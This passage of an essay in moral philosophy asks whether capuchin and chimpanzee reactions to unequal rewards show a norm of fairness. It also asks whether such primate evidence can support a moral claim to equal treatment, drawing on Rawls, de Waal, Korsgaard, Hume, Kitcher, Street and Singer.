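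Some researchers model motives directly. Torsell, in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, asks whether individuals who dislike inequality can survive in competition with selfish ones. In this approach, individuals act on their preferences, but whether a preference spreads depends on the material rewards it brings. This is true of a dislike of inequality too, even though the individuals who have it aren't thinking about those rewards.

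Experiments can also separate the motives by testing whether people still share when they know there will be no more joint work. Someone who shares only to keep a partner should stop, while someone who thinks the partner is owed half should continue. Most of Hamann's three-year-olds shared equally after joint work even when they knew there would be no second turn.

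## Is a reaction to unequal pay a norm?

Even if a capuchin refuses cucumber because its neighbour is getting grapes, the argument from monkeys works only if the refusal expresses a norm of equal treatment. An animal can mind that its neighbour gets better food without holding anyone to a standard. Researchers and philosophers have proposed several tests for telling a norm from a private grievance. Primates do best on these tests when dealing with fights and rank, and worst when dividing food.

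### Wanting, envying and resenting

An office worker learns that a colleague in the same job earns more than she does. She may simply want more money, now that she knows the firm can afford it, and a raise would then satisfy her even if his pay went up too. If she envies him, a cut in his pay would please her even though she gained nothing. If she resents the difference as a wrong, a good explanation, such as that he works nights, might end her resentment. And if she believes that people who do the same job should get the same pay, she would have to object even if she were the one earning more.

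Any of these could lead her to stop working, so a refusal alone doesn't reveal the motive. Even experiments with people have this problem. Christen and Glock (2012), in *The (Limited) Space for Justice in Social Animals*, describe a version of the impunity game in which the proposer never learns whether the other player accepted. Between 30% and 40% of players still rejected unfair offers. They may have been angry, or they may not have wanted to take part in something unfair, though experimenters can at least ask people which it was.

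In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls distinguished envy from resentment. He described envy as hostility towards another person's greater good even though that good takes nothing away from us. An envious person may give up something of their own just to deprive the other person of that good. We can explain envy without a moral principle, since it is enough that we notice the other person is better off. Resentment is a moral feeling, because people who resent having less must think that an unjust institution or someone's wrongful conduct is to blame, and must be prepared to show why.

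The capuchin's situation fits the description of envy well, since it loses nothing when its neighbour gets a grape, but its behaviour fits less well, because refusing the cucumber doesn't deprive the neighbour of anything. Chimpanzees in the ultimatum game could have destroyed a partner's larger share but usually let the partner keep it. Rawls also described a reverse of envy, in which the better-off begrudge others a rise to their own level, which might best describe a high-ranking chimpanzee that stops trading when a subordinate gets grapes.

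The social disappointment that Engelmann and colleagues proposed is closer to resentment than to envy, because resentment requires someone to blame, and here that can only be the experimenter. But capuchins, at least, do not seem to hold a grudge. Brosnan (2014), in *Justice- and Fairness-Related Behaviors in Nonhuman Primates*, describes an experiment in which one person always handed over the food on offer and another failed to do so in up to half of trials. When the monkeys could choose whom to trade with, they chose each person equally often. Brosnan suggests that laboratory monkeys are used to getting nothing after a wrong answer, and may have been trying to correct their own mistakes.

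Whether an animal can feel resentment also depends on how much the word implies. Brosnan (2011), in *An evolutionary perspective on morality*, quotes Adam Smith, who listed resentment among the passions that people share with "the brutes". Smith also observed that children and dogs get angry at inanimate objects that hurt them. This anger involves no belief that anyone has done wrong, so animals could feel it without feeling what Rawls called resentment.

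Marc Bekoff and Jessica Pierce, who argue in *Wild Justice* (2009) that many animals have a moral life, reply that envy and a sense of justice go together, because an animal feels envious only if it feels shortchanged. Christen and Glock answer that feeling shortchanged requires more than the experiments show. An animal would have to recognise that the rules of division apply to others too, and that others could be the ones to miss out.

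It may be too demanding to require that an animal recognize that others could have the same complaint. A king who thinks the best food belongs to kings has a sense of his due, although he doesn't think a servant could have the same complaint. He relies on a rule, but it is a rule of privilege. An animal could likewise feel cheated of its due without any idea of equal treatment.

### What makes a pattern a rule

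Christen and Glock set out six conditions for saying that a community shares a rule.

1. The rule is a standard for judging behaviour as correct or incorrect.
2. It is part of the reason why members act as they do.
3. It is general, covering any number of occasions.
4. Members rarely depart from it.
5. Members who depart from it face sanctions.
6. Members generally accept those sanctions.

They explain the first condition by comparing Kepler's laws of planetary motion with a traffic code. Astronomers would have to revise Kepler's laws if planets turned out not to follow elliptical paths, but when a driver strays onto the wrong side of the road, the driver is at fault and the code doesn't need revising. A monkey that expects a grape and gets cucumber may, like the astronomers, just have made a prediction that failed. To show that the monkey has a norm, an observer would have to show that it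 disapproves and isn't merely surprised.

Christen and Glock see no compelling reason to deny that animals can follow shared rules. If group members react to what one animal does, and that animal adjusts its behaviour in response, this can show that they treat some actions as correct and others as incorrect. Christen and Glock do have doubts about rules of justice, which often depend on what someone deserves. Judging what someone deserves usually requires knowing what they intended, and researchers dispute whether any animal thinks about the intentions of others.

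That objection is stronger against some rules than others. To follow a rule that everyone who pulled the rope gets the same amount, an animal has to notice who pulled and who got what, but it doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions. Equal division might therefore be one of the easier rules of justice for an animal to follow, and it is reasonable to look for evidence of it.

### Do bystanders object?

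An objection from a bystander would be better evidence of a norm than a monkey's protest about its own cucumber. Some philosophers and psychologists accept only punishment by uninvolved bystanders as evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think only such punishment shows that an animal is responding to a broken rule rather than a frustrated preference.

There is very little evidence of this kind for the division of food. Christen and Glock found that in almost all the experiments the animals cared only about their own treatment. They also found little sign, in captivity or in the wild, that primates enforce any rule of distribution on behalf of third parties. In an experiment that Katrin Riedl and colleagues published in 2012, chimpanzees retaliated against a thief that took their own food but did not punish one that took another chimpanzee's. Critics reply that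 such experiments probably miss many of the ways animals punish.

Apes pay attention to how others behave towards third parties. De Waal cites experiments in which apes preferred to approach a person who had shared food with other apes. But a hungry ape has a selfish reason to remember who is generous. Captive chimpanzees also looked longer at videos of chimpanzees killing an infant than at videos of adults fighting or of chimpanzees hunting monkeys. They might have a norm against harming infants, or they may just have been surprised, since people and animals look longer at whatever surprises them.

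The best evidence that primates intervene in others' affairs comes from fights. High-ranking male chimpanzees often break up fights between females or youngsters. Most chimpanzees side with their friends and relatives, but de Waal found that males in this role ignored such ties. When researchers temporarily removed the males that policed a group of macaques, the group became less stable, and grooming and play suffered. High-ranking male macaques and chimpanzees also sometimes intervene on the loser's side.

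De Waal sees a rudimentary form of justice in this impartiality. The male may also be acting in his own interest, since a stable group benefits the top-ranking animal and intervening displays his power, as Brosnan points out. He could still be upholding a norm, just as police officers uphold the law while working for pay. The larger problem for the argument from monkeys is that these males enforce peace, and nobody has reported them making one animal give half its fruit to another.

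Outside primates, the clearest case of third-party punishment comes from cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish. Cleaners prefer the larger fish's mucus, but eating it harms the larger fish, and a male chases a female partner that eats it. Brosnan notes that the same species does not react when a partner gets a better reward. Punishing a partner and minding unequal rewards are evidently separate abilities, so finding one in an animal is not evidence that it has the other.

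Bystander punishment may also be too strict a requirement for a norm. How often people punish on behalf of others varies between cultures, and some research suggests they are less willing to do it than economic experiments had implied. A human group could uphold a norm mostly by gossiping about offenders or avoiding them. So the absence of bystander punishment doesn't show that monkeys lack a norm of fair division, but without it their protests look like complaints on their own behalf.

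### Does the favoured animal hold back?

A rule of equal treatment would also restrain the animal that is better off. Some chimpanzees in Texas did refuse grapes when a partner got carrot, though perhaps out of fear. Chimpanzees on Ngamba Island stole slightly less from their friends.

The token version of the ultimatum game is a better test than it may seem, because the chimpanzee proposers also chose between the tokens when their partner had no say. Brosnan, who helped run the experiment, observes that animals with a sense of fairness should have preferred the equal token in that condition too, but the chimpanzees usually chose the token that gave them the larger share.

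To tell whether animals are following a rule or only fear punishment, an observer has to see what they do when they can break the rule unpunished. De Waal describes such an experiment with macaques. Low-ranking males stayed away from females while a dominant male watched from a transparent box, but mated freely once the researchers took him away. When he came back, they were unusually nervous and bared their teeth at him in wide, submissive grins. The researchers took this as a sign that the males knew they had violated a social code.

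De Waal suggests that the males may have internalised the rule to some degree. But they broke it as soon as it was safe, and their nervousness is what we would expect if they feared punishment. As a caution, De Waal himself cites research on dogs, which found that their guilty look after a misdeed is mostly a reaction to the owner's behaviour.

Play offers somewhat better evidence of restraint. Bekoff argues that large dogs hold back when they play with smaller ones, and that other dogs tend to exclude those that play too roughly. A dog that holds back gives up an easy advantage, but it gets to keep playing. The evidence from primates is less consistent. When young chimpanzees play with a younger partner, they give more of the panting laughs that signal play if the partner's mother is watching, which may keep her from stepping in. Gorillas that gained an advantage in a play fight tried to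 keep it.

### Do animals put unequal shares right?

De Waal's own test asks whether animals correct departures from an ideal. A spider repairs a damaged web until it works again, and in de Waal's view many animals treat their relationships in a similar way. About thirty species of primates reconcile after fights. Two male chimpanzees may chase each other screaming into a tree, and ten minutes later one holds out a hand and they embrace. Sometimes a female brings two rivals together by leading one of them over to the other, then leaves once both are grooming her. (The males carry on grooming each other.)

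These are clearly corrections, because the animals were on good terms before and are again afterwards. De Waal puts protests against unequal rewards in the same category and says they restore harmony, but that comparison is weaker. If equal shares were the ideal, a monkey that refused its cucumber would move further from it, because the monkey would have nothing while its partner kept the better reward.

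A protest could still lead to a correction indirectly, if it made others share. Takimoto and Fujita (2011), whose experiment Christen and Glock describe, tested something close to this in capuchins. One monkey could open either of two containers. Its own food was the same in both, but one held better food for its partner. When the partner had helped with the task, the monkey chose the container with the better food more often than when no partner was there to receive it. When the partner had not helped, the monkey showed no such preference, but it did not choose the worse food as a punishment either.

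The monkeys seem to have taken into account whether a partner had helped, which a wish for their own food would not explain. But they lost nothing by being generous, and the experiment gave the idle partners no chance to help. As Christen and Glock point out, those partners had done nothing wrong, so there was no violation to correct.

### Building blocks

De Waal's conclusion is more cautious than the famous video might suggest. He distinguishes norms between two individuals from norms for the community. He finds plenty of norms between individuals in primates, which reconcile, play by rules and protest on their own behalf. He finds far fewer signs of community norms, such as policing, mediation, and chimpanzees poking the alpha male awake when a fight gets out of hand.

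People ask what would happen if everyone behaved in a certain way, and they judge the treatment of strangers. De Waal, following Adam Smith's idea of an impartial spectator, thinks this disinterestedness makes an emotion moral. He sees little evidence of it in other animals, and wrote in 2013, "I am reluctant to call a chimpanzee a 'moral being.'" He grants that nobody knows whether animals feel any obligation. They may judge their own behaviour only by whether it gets them what they want.

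On this account, primates have building blocks of morality, including empathy and a simple sense of fairness, and humans later added concern for the whole community. De Waal thinks warfare drove part of this change, because larger groups with deadlier enemies needed more cohesion. He also thinks language helped people state general rules and pass them on.

The reaction to unequal pay is one of the weaker building blocks of morality. Even if the reaction is real, it falls entirely on the self-interested side of de Waal's distinction. The policing of fights is closer to what he thinks morality requires, although it has received much less attention in arguments about equality.

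### Korsgaard's objection

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard denies that these abilities are even building blocks of morality. In a 2006 commentary on de Waal's work, quoted in Fitzpatrick's *Animal Morality* (2017), she argues that the essence of morality is "normative self-government", the ability to judge what we ought to do and to act on that judgement. A person who feels an urge can step back from it and ask, "but should I be moved in that way?" An animal without this ability acts on its strongest motive, however kind that motive may be. Korsgaard considers altruism a different thing, so in her view a more altruistic ape would be no closer to morality.

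The office worker can do what Korsgaard describes. When she learns that her colleague works nights, she can ask whether her resentment still gives her a reason to complain, and she may conclude that it doesn't. This ability is also part of resentment as Rawls understood it, because people who can't consider whether their complaint is justified can hardly be prepared to justify it.

The token exchange task doesn't test whether an animal can tell unfair treatment from bad luck. Christen and Glock illustrate this difference with a lottery. Someone who pays the same as everyone else for a ticket and wins less has been unlucky, but someone who has to pay more for the same ticket has grounds for complaint. A capuchin in the task sees that its neighbour got a grape, but not whether the difference came from luck, a rule or favouritism. Experimenters have varied one possible justification, the amount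 of work, and neither capuchins nor chimpanzees have reliably taken into account whether a neighbour worked as hard as they did.

Critics object that Korsgaard's standard would exclude much of human morality. People who jump into a river to save a stranger seldom stop to examine their motives. Korsgaard can reply that they are able to reflect even if they didn't then. That reply doesn't cover small children. Hamann's three-year-olds gave up a marble after working with a partner, and few of them could have examined their reasons. If they are not yet moral, then a fairly robust habit of equal sharing can exist without morality.

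The philosopher Mark Rowlands questions whether reflection can give an animal the control over its motives that Korsgaard's argument requires. If an animal's motives control it, it isn't clear why thoughts about those motives would give it any more control, since something must also control the thoughts. Rowlands imagines a man, Myshkin (named after the prince in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*), who reliably feels compassion and helps people but cannot examine his feelings. Myshkin seems to act for moral reasons, even if he is not responsible for what he does. Rowlands thinks some animals may be like him.

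This defence works better for compassion than for protest. Another creature's suffering is bad whoever notices it, so a feeling that reliably responds to suffering is arguably responding to something moral. A capuchin annoyed at being given cucumber is responding to its own reward. For the defence to cover fairness, an animal would have to respond to unfair treatment whether it or another animal was the victim, and the experiments on unequal pay don't provide evidence of this.

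### Norms without reflection

Other researchers think morality is the wrong standard, because many human norms, such as those for greeting and queuing, are not moral. The philosopher Kristin Andrews, in *Naive Normativity* (2020), proposes that social norms require only four abilities: recognising other agents, telling group members from outsiders, learning the group's traditions from others, and being aware that some behaviour is appropriate. Andrews argues that chimpanzees largely share the human style of social cognition, but calls the evidence for norms in great apes preliminary.

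The fourth ability matters most and is the hardest to observe. Andrews and Brosnan have since joined Westra, Fitzpatrick and others in suggesting a way to avoid looking for it directly. *In search of animal normativity* (2024) proposes looking for normative regularities, which it defines as socially maintained patterns of behavioural conformity within a community. A pattern is socially maintained if members keep to it because others reward those who do or punish those who don't.

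They model this on the study of animal culture. In the 1990s that field was stuck on whether animals could teach and imitate, abilities that sceptics considered essential to culture. Researchers then began to look for behavioural traditions first and study the psychology afterwards, and they have since found traditions in species from chimpanzees to fruit flies.

One possible example comes from a zoo where the female chimpanzees had an odd, inefficient way of walking with their arms crossed. Two new females joined the group. One soon took up the walk, and she later seemed better integrated than the other, who didn't. If the others accepted her because she walked as they did, the walk would be a normative regularity. But there were only two newcomers, and the one who took up the walk may have been more inclined both to copy others and to make friends.

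The definition is broad. Mormon crickets march in swarms and eat those that fail to keep moving, so marching seems to count as a norm among crickets. Westra and colleagues accept this because they think norms can rest on simple dispositions as well as on elaborate thought. The crickets meet two of Christen and Glock's conditions, since they rarely deviate and deviants face sanctions, but there is no sign that the rule is part of their reason for marching.

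The capuchins' refusals are poor evidence of a norm, even as Westra and colleagues define one. They mention the capuchins' apparent expectations about rewards as behaviour that people may be inclined to describe as a protest against broken rules. But only the experimenter, who is not a member of the monkeys' community, rewards them unequally. The monkey that gets the grape is not penalised, and no other monkey is involved.

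The experiment in which two capuchins pulled a heavy bar is more promising, because pairs did badly when one partner kept taking the grape. A monkey that stops pulling for a greedy partner deprives it of food, whether or not it means to punish. To show a norm of sharing, researchers would also have to find that most members of the colony share, and that they do so because partners stop pulling for monkeys that don't.

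### Is the dispute about words?

Fitzpatrick argues that much of the debate is at cross purposes. Korsgaard and Rowlands are analysing a concept to work out what it takes for a creature to be subject to moral reasons at all. De Waal, Bekoff and Pierce are studying something more like a natural kind, a category that exists in nature whatever people call it, such as water. They class certain abilities together because these evolved to help animals live and cooperate in groups.

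This explains why their exchanges settle so little. De Waal answered Korsgaard by comparing morality to a tower and saying that animals occupy several of its floors. He thought it would be odd to call only the top floor the tower. But Korsgaard claims that the capacities on the lower floors aren't part of morality. That could be true even if empathy and reflection share an evolutionary history, so his claim about evolution and her analysis of obligation don't refute each other.

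Fitzpatrick thinks that even the researchers who study morality as a natural kind disagree mostly about labels. Some count any ability that promotes cooperation as moral, while others require rules, or rules that cover the whole community. Psychologists who studied memory found that it was several abilities with different mechanisms in the brain. Fitzpatrick recommends dividing up morality in the same way, and asking whether animals have particular, well-defined abilities instead of whether they are moral.

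The diagnosis is persuasive for empathy and policing, where the two sides mostly accept the same observations. It fits unequal pay less well, because researchers still disagree about whether the animals compare rewards at all. Even if everyone agreed on how to use "norm" and "morality", nobody would yet know whether a capuchin would refuse to trade with an experimenter who had shortchanged two other monkeys, or whether a favoured chimpanzee would give up its grape if its partner could never retaliate. Experiments could answer these questions about behaviour.

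On the broad definition, primates probably do have norms about who gets what, but those norms may not require equal shares. De Waal describes a good candidate. He kept water from a large troop of rhesus monkeys for three hours and then gave them a single basin. The adults came to drink in order of rank, while infants and juveniles drank alongside the highest-ranking males. From their third year, the others increasingly excluded and punished the young monkeys until they also waited their turn by rank. The troop taught its young a rule that gave higher-ranking monkeys first access to something scarce.

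## Can facts about primates support a moral claim?

De Waal's rhesus monkeys drank water in order of rank, but nobody concludes from this that people ought to do the same. People who conclude from the capuchins that everyone ought to be treated equally must therefore be relying on something besides monkey behaviour.

### Hume's point about "is" and "ought"

The philosopher David Hume raised the general problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He noticed that writers on morality would describe God or human affairs and then suddenly begin to say what ought to be done. Since "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", Hume thought they should explain how it could follow from those descriptions.

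In *Hume on Is and Ought*, Pigden treats the claim that "ought" cannot be derived from "is" as a point about logic. An argument is logically valid if its form alone guarantees that true premises lead to a true conclusion. "Fritz is a bachelor, therefore Fritz has no wife" is not valid in this sense, because "Obama is a Democrat, therefore Obama has no trousers" has the same form, with a true premise and a false conclusion. The first argument becomes valid if we add the premise that a bachelor is a man with no wife. The conclusion of a valid argument contains only what is already in the premises, so an argument with "ought" in its conclusion but not in its premises is invalid.

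The argument "monkeys and people resist unequal rewards, therefore people ought to resist unequal rewards" is invalid. It has the same form as "chimpanzees and people kill infants, therefore people ought to kill infants". Both would be valid if we added the premise that people ought to do whatever they and other primates do, but that premise is plainly false. The argument from monkeys needs a true moral premise that leads to equal treatment.

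The logician Arthur Prior found a small exception to Hume's rule. From "capuchins refuse cucumber" it follows that either capuchins refuse cucumber or employers ought to pay everyone the same. But the inference is equally valid if "the same" is replaced with "different amounts", so it doesn't support equal pay. Pigden restates the rule to exclude such cases.

The rule doesn't make facts irrelevant to morality, show that moral claims merely express feelings, or rule out defining moral words in terms of natural facts. Hume defined a virtue as whatever gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval, and on Pigden's reading he meant people's feelings when they are informed and unbiased. If that definition is correct, facts about human approval can settle moral questions. Facts about capuchins still couldn't, because the definition depends on the feelings of unbiased humans, and a protesting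 capuchin is reacting to its own treatment.

Millgram (1997) notes in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)* that scholars disagree about what Hume meant. De Waal thinks Hume was only urging caution, and that later philosophers turned his advice into "Hume's guillotine", which they use to separate biology from ethics altogether. De Waal may be right about the history, but the argument from monkeys is invalid on either reading.

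### Do animals have an "ought" of their own?

De Waal tries to narrow the gap between "is" and "ought" by arguing that animals pursue standards too, as a spider does when it mends its web. He suggests that if the human "ought" reflects a preference for some social outcomes over others, similar preferences seem to guide other animals.

This is a good reason for biologists to mention goals and standards when they describe animals. But saying that an animal pursues a standard still only describes the animal. A spider's web "ought" to have no holes because the spider needs it intact, but that need doesn't give a fly any reason to repair it.

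Fitzpatrick similarly distinguishes two senses of "morality". In the descriptive sense, a neo-Nazi may have a morality, since he holds beliefs about right and wrong. In the normative sense, which concerns what morality really requires, those beliefs are false or irrational. De Waal's evidence could at most show that primates have a morality in the descriptive sense. To draw a conclusion from it about what people owe one another, we still need a moral premise, and four candidates are worth examining.

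### What is natural is right

The most plausible version of this premise is that people tend to fare well under arrangements that suit their nature and badly under those that frustrate it. If resentment of unequal treatment is part of human nature, an unequal society will keep provoking it. This is close to the activist's lesson that Sedivy drew from the capuchin video.

But nature also includes behaviour that nobody would recommend. De Waal published a photograph of an adult male chimpanzee swinging a four-year-old around with its foot in his mouth, to punish it for showing too much interest in a female. Christen and Glock recall that people took research on chimpanzee warfare as evidence that humans are warlike by nature. If being natural makes something right, the same reasoning supports war as well as equal pay.

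Equal concern for strangers may be one of the less natural parts of morality. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) cites Hume's remark that people love their children more than their nephews, and their nephews more than their cousins. Natural selection explains this, because closer relatives share more genes. Singer sees no evolutionary advantage in caring about others simply because they belong to the same species.

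A defender could reply that only the standards that primates enforce on one another should count. This might exclude infanticide. Christen and Glock say that third parties do not punish it, but Fitzpatrick cites research in which uninvolved chimpanzees protested loudly and intervened when others attacked infants. The restriction would weaken the argument from monkeys, however, because it would count rank, which macaques enforce by punishment, but not equal shares, which no researcher has reported bystanders enforcing.

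We could instead keep only the natural dispositions that make lives go better. That would be a sensible principle, but then the reason for treating people equally would be that it makes their lives go better, and it would no longer matter whether the disposition is natural.

### Ought implies can

De Waal compares moral rules to traffic rules. Nobody can work out the traffic code from a description of a car, but a rule that requires something cars cannot do would be pointless. Likewise, a morality has to suit the species it is for. Philosophers call this "ought implies can", and it is the least controversial of the four premises.

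The principle that people are obliged to do only what they can do rules out some obligations but can't create any. To derive a duty of equal treatment from it, we would have to show that people cannot live under any other rule. They can, since most recorded societies have been very unequal. Even the capuchins in van Wolkenten's experiment accepted the worse reward about four times out of five.

De Waal's own evidence on self-control also shows that an inherited impulse doesn't determine what an animal can do. Chimpanzees can delay taking a reward for up to 18 minutes while more accumulates, and they play with toys in the meantime, apparently to distract themselves. If chimpanzees can resist food in front of them, human tendencies to resent unequal pay and to grab the larger share don't make either equal or unequal pay impossible.

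A weaker but more useful principle is that rules people constantly resent need a better justification than rules people accept easily, because they are hard to enforce and make many people unhappy. This is reasonable, but applying it requires knowing what people resent. Christen and Glock report that people tend to care more about fair procedures than about fair outcomes, and may accept an unfair division more readily than an equal one that came from an unfair procedure. Brosnan wrote in 2011 that no study had found a negative response in primates to differences in effort. Someone designing a pay system would therefore learn little from the capuchins about which differences in pay employees will tolerate.

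"Ought implies can" does help to answer people who say that equality is contrary to human nature. Examples of people sharing equally without great difficulty are enough to refute them, and Hamann's three-year-olds shared equally after working together. An ape that shared equally would be weaker evidence, because something possible for an ape might be impossible for a human.

### What age and agreement add to an intuition

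The third premise is that an ancient and widely shared intuition is evidence that a moral judgement is sound. This fits the method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, which he developed from an idea of the philosopher Nelson Goodman. We start with judgements we are confident about, such as that two children who did the same chore should get the same treat, and look for general principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, we revise one or the other, and continue until all our principles and judgements fit together. Any judgement can be revised, but each has some weight at the start.

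A capuchin has no considered judgement to contribute to this process, so its refusal can matter only indirectly, as evidence of where a human judgement came from. The question is then whether people should trust a judgement more when they learn that other species have something like it.

Agreement is good evidence when the groups reached their views independently and would probably have disagreed if the view were false. Suppose five groups all favour equal treatment, and we start with no idea whether they are right. Suppose also that each group is 1.5 times as likely to favour equal treatment if that view is right as if it is wrong.

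| How the five groups came to agree | Odds that the judgement is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Each reached it independently | 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| All inherited it unchanged from one ancestor | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Each would have reached it whether or not it was right | 1 to 1 | 50% |

If humans and capuchins inherited their reaction to unequal treatment from a common ancestor, the two reactions have the same source, so the capuchins' reaction adds almost no evidence for the moral claim beyond what the human one provides. This is a problem for the popular argument, which assumes a common inheritance.

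If the reaction evolved separately in the two species, as Brosnan thinks, they provide more independent evidence. But a dislike of unequal rewards might have evolved repeatedly because it helped animals get more food. That would explain the agreement whether or not unequal rewards are wrong, which is the case in the last row of the table.

The age of an intuition could still matter if evolution had weeded out mistaken ones. People are good at judging where a thrown stone will land, partly because their ancestors threw things for a very long time and often went hungry when they missed. People might likewise judge well about sharing food in a small group, which their ancestors also did for a very long time. But a hunter who misjudges a throw loses the prey, while it is less clear what someone would lose by making a moral mistake that helped them get along with their group.

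Many old and widespread judgements have also turned out to be wrong. Kitcher (2012), in *Précis of The Ethical Project*, gives the example of ancient laws that punished a man for killing another man's child by putting his own child to death. Slavery is another example. In the eighteenth century, the American Quaker John Woolman, unlike most of his contemporaries, felt uneasy when his employer asked him to write a contract for the sale of a woman. He became confident that slavery was wrong only after long arguments with people who disagreed.

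Defenders of equal treatment can reply that their intuition has survived this sort of argument, while the intuitions behind slavery have not. That is a good reason to trust it, but the reason depends on criticism that only humans have made.

### Does morality have a job to do?

Kitcher offers the most developed version of the fourth premise, that morality has a function and equal treatment serves it. He begins with what he calls psychological altruism, in which an animal adjusts its own wishes, emotions and intentions to those it perceives in others, without expecting a later reward. Chimpanzees and bonobos have enough of it to live in mixed groups, but they often fail to respond to one another's wishes. They quarrel and must then groom for a long time to restore peace, which limits the size of their groups.

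Kitcher argues that human ancestors faced the same problem until they learned to tell themselves "Don't do that!" when an action was likely to cause trouble. At first they obeyed out of fear. Over tens of thousands of years, small bands agreed on rules and taught them to their young. The earliest rules probably required sharing and forbade violence. Kitcher therefore sees ethics as a social technology whose original function was to remedy failures of altruism.

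Kitcher compares ethical progress with progress in transport. Engineers improve vehicles by solving problems, without working towards a perfect vehicle that already exists. Solutions also create new problems, as cars created a need for traffic lights. In ethics, rules about sharing led to a division of labour, which gave people more ways to live but also made them less equal. Kitcher proposes a return to the original function of ethics on a worldwide scale, so that everyone has a serious and equal opportunity to live a worthwhile life. That is a kind of equal treatment, but it doesn't require equal pay.

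Writers who cite the capuchins present them as an example to follow, whereas Kitcher uses chimpanzees and bonobos to show what life is like without ethics. His argument depends on two claims, that these apes' altruism is limited and that this causes conflict. The evidence for those claims is far better than the evidence that apes object to unequal rewards, which his argument does not require.

Kitcher's history may still be wrong. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, argue that humans needed rules long before Kitcher's estimated date of at least 50,000 years ago. They would have needed them to raise children together, teach toolmaking, and develop language, which is of little use if everyone lies. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Ethical Project* points out that the history's accuracy matters because a merely possible origin can't show what the original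 function of ethics was. It adds that Kitcher sometimes claims only that ethics could have developed in a certain way.

A more basic difficulty is that a function doesn't create an obligation to fulfil it. A thumbscrew has a function, and a torturer can make it work better, but no one is obliged to use or improve it. Braddock and Rosenberg compare the "ought" in Kitcher's earliest rules to the advice that you ought to use a Phillips screwdriver on a Phillips screw. This "ought" isn't mysterious, and Hume would not have objected to it, but it applies only to people who want to drive the screw.

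Such a rule also depends on circumstances. If some cheap source of energy ended all scarcity, failing to act altruistically might do no harm, and the rules against it would have no function. In extreme scarcity, two people with only enough food for one would both be worse off if they shared it equally. Most people think moral rules would still hold after scarcity ended, which suggests they don't regard those rules merely as remedies.

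Christen and Glock raise a further problem for any argument that recommends equality because it sustains cooperation. A society may not need everyone's cooperation, and could run as smoothly, or more smoothly, if it shut out a poor minority. If cooperation were the reason for justice, that minority would have no grounds for complaint.

Kitcher asks people who reject morality altogether what alternative they have in mind, since without morality they would be back in the uneasy social life of chimpanzees. This gives almost anyone a good reason to want some morality, but it doesn't establish whom that morality should protect. He tells people who would exclude a minority that their proposal would have to win support in a conversation among all human beings in which everyone gives weight to everyone else's wishes.

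This reply protects the minority, since it is hard to imagine them agreeing. But it does so because Kitcher's rules for the conversation already give each person a say. He proposes these rules, and they may well be good, but he didn't find them by studying the function of early ethics. The functional premise can support equal treatment if we combine it with a commitment to take everyone's wishes seriously, but then much of the moral support comes from that commitment.

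### When an evolved origin is a reason for doubt

Some philosophers instead think that people should be less confident in a moral belief if natural selection explains why they hold it and would have produced it whether or not it was true. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, observes that most of this debate concerns what follows if natural selection explains parts of morality but never selected for true moral beliefs.

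The philosopher Richard Joyce illustrates the idea in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) with a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Someone who learns that their belief came entirely from the pill should stop relying on that belief until they find independent evidence, even though it is true. Joyce thinks evolution may have affected moral beliefs in a similar way. An ancestor who believed there was a lion nearby usually benefited only if there was one, so we can't explain why the ability to form such beliefs evolved without mentioning lions. But a belief that cheating is wrong could have helped an ancestor keep partners even if nothing is really wrong. Joyce's argument therefore challenges the justification for moral beliefs but doesn't show that they are false.

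*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) directs a similar argument at realism, the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our attitudes. Street's first premise is that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Nearly everyone thinks that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that a person who has helped us deserves help in return. Creatures that saw kinship as a reason to attack someone would have left few descendants.

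Realists then have to say how evolution's influence relates to the independent moral truths. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our values to match those truths. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If there is a relation, realists must presumably say that ancestors who grasped moral truths had more descendants. Street considers this bad science, since we can explain the same values more simply by how they affected behaviour. Parents who felt they should feed their children had more surviving children, whether or not the feeling was correct.

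Street's solution is to give up realism. On one antirealist view, what a person has reason to do depends on what they would value in reflective equilibrium. Evolution's influence is then no threat, because evolution helped create the values on which the truth depends. Equal treatment could still be a sound principle for people whose values support it on reflection, but someone with very different values might have no reason to accept it.

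Street also uses primates as evidence. Chimpanzees seem to feel that receiving help with grooming or a dispute over rank counts in favour of helping in return, which suggests that humans inherited similar tendencies instead of reasoning their way to them. Writers who use monkeys to show that our sense of fairness evolved long ago therefore provide evidence for Street's first premise. The more evolution can explain that sense, the harder it is to treat it as independent evidence of moral truth.

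The weakness of the animal experiments limits this argument too. If monkeys don't compare their rewards with a neighbour's, their behaviour isn't evidence that evolution produced the human belief in equal pay. Street's argument doesn't depend on that evidence, because it rests mainly on survival, care for relatives and returning favours. It therefore challenges realism about value in general, but gives no special reason to doubt the moral claim to equal treatment.

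### Singer's doubts about some intuitions

Singer uses evolution more selectively. In one thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you throw a switch that diverts it towards one. Most people say you should throw the switch, but that you should not push a stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this too would kill one person to save five. The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains as they considered such dilemmas, and found that cases like the footbridge produced more activity in areas associated with emotion.

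Singer thinks people are reluctant to push someone because their ancestors could kill one another at close range for most of their history, but not by throwing a switch. In *Should we trust our moral intuitions?* (2007), he argues that the age of a method of harming people has no ethical significance, so blowing people up is no better than clubbing them to death. He concludes that an evolved reluctance to push someone is a poor objection to a moral theory that recommends pushing. In a short commentary, *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism* (2005), he also rejects reflective equilibrium as a way to test moral theories, because it gives such reactions weight.

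Singer doesn't apply this argument to unequal pay, but it extends easily to that case. He traces the idea of justice to reciprocity among animals that groom one another and may attack those that take favours without returning them. If our anger at getting less than a neighbour has a similar origin, Singer's reasoning suggests that we shouldn't treat the anger itself as proof that someone has wronged us. Brosnan's account strengthens this suspicion, because natural selection would favour a protest that won an animal more food whether or not the protest was justified.

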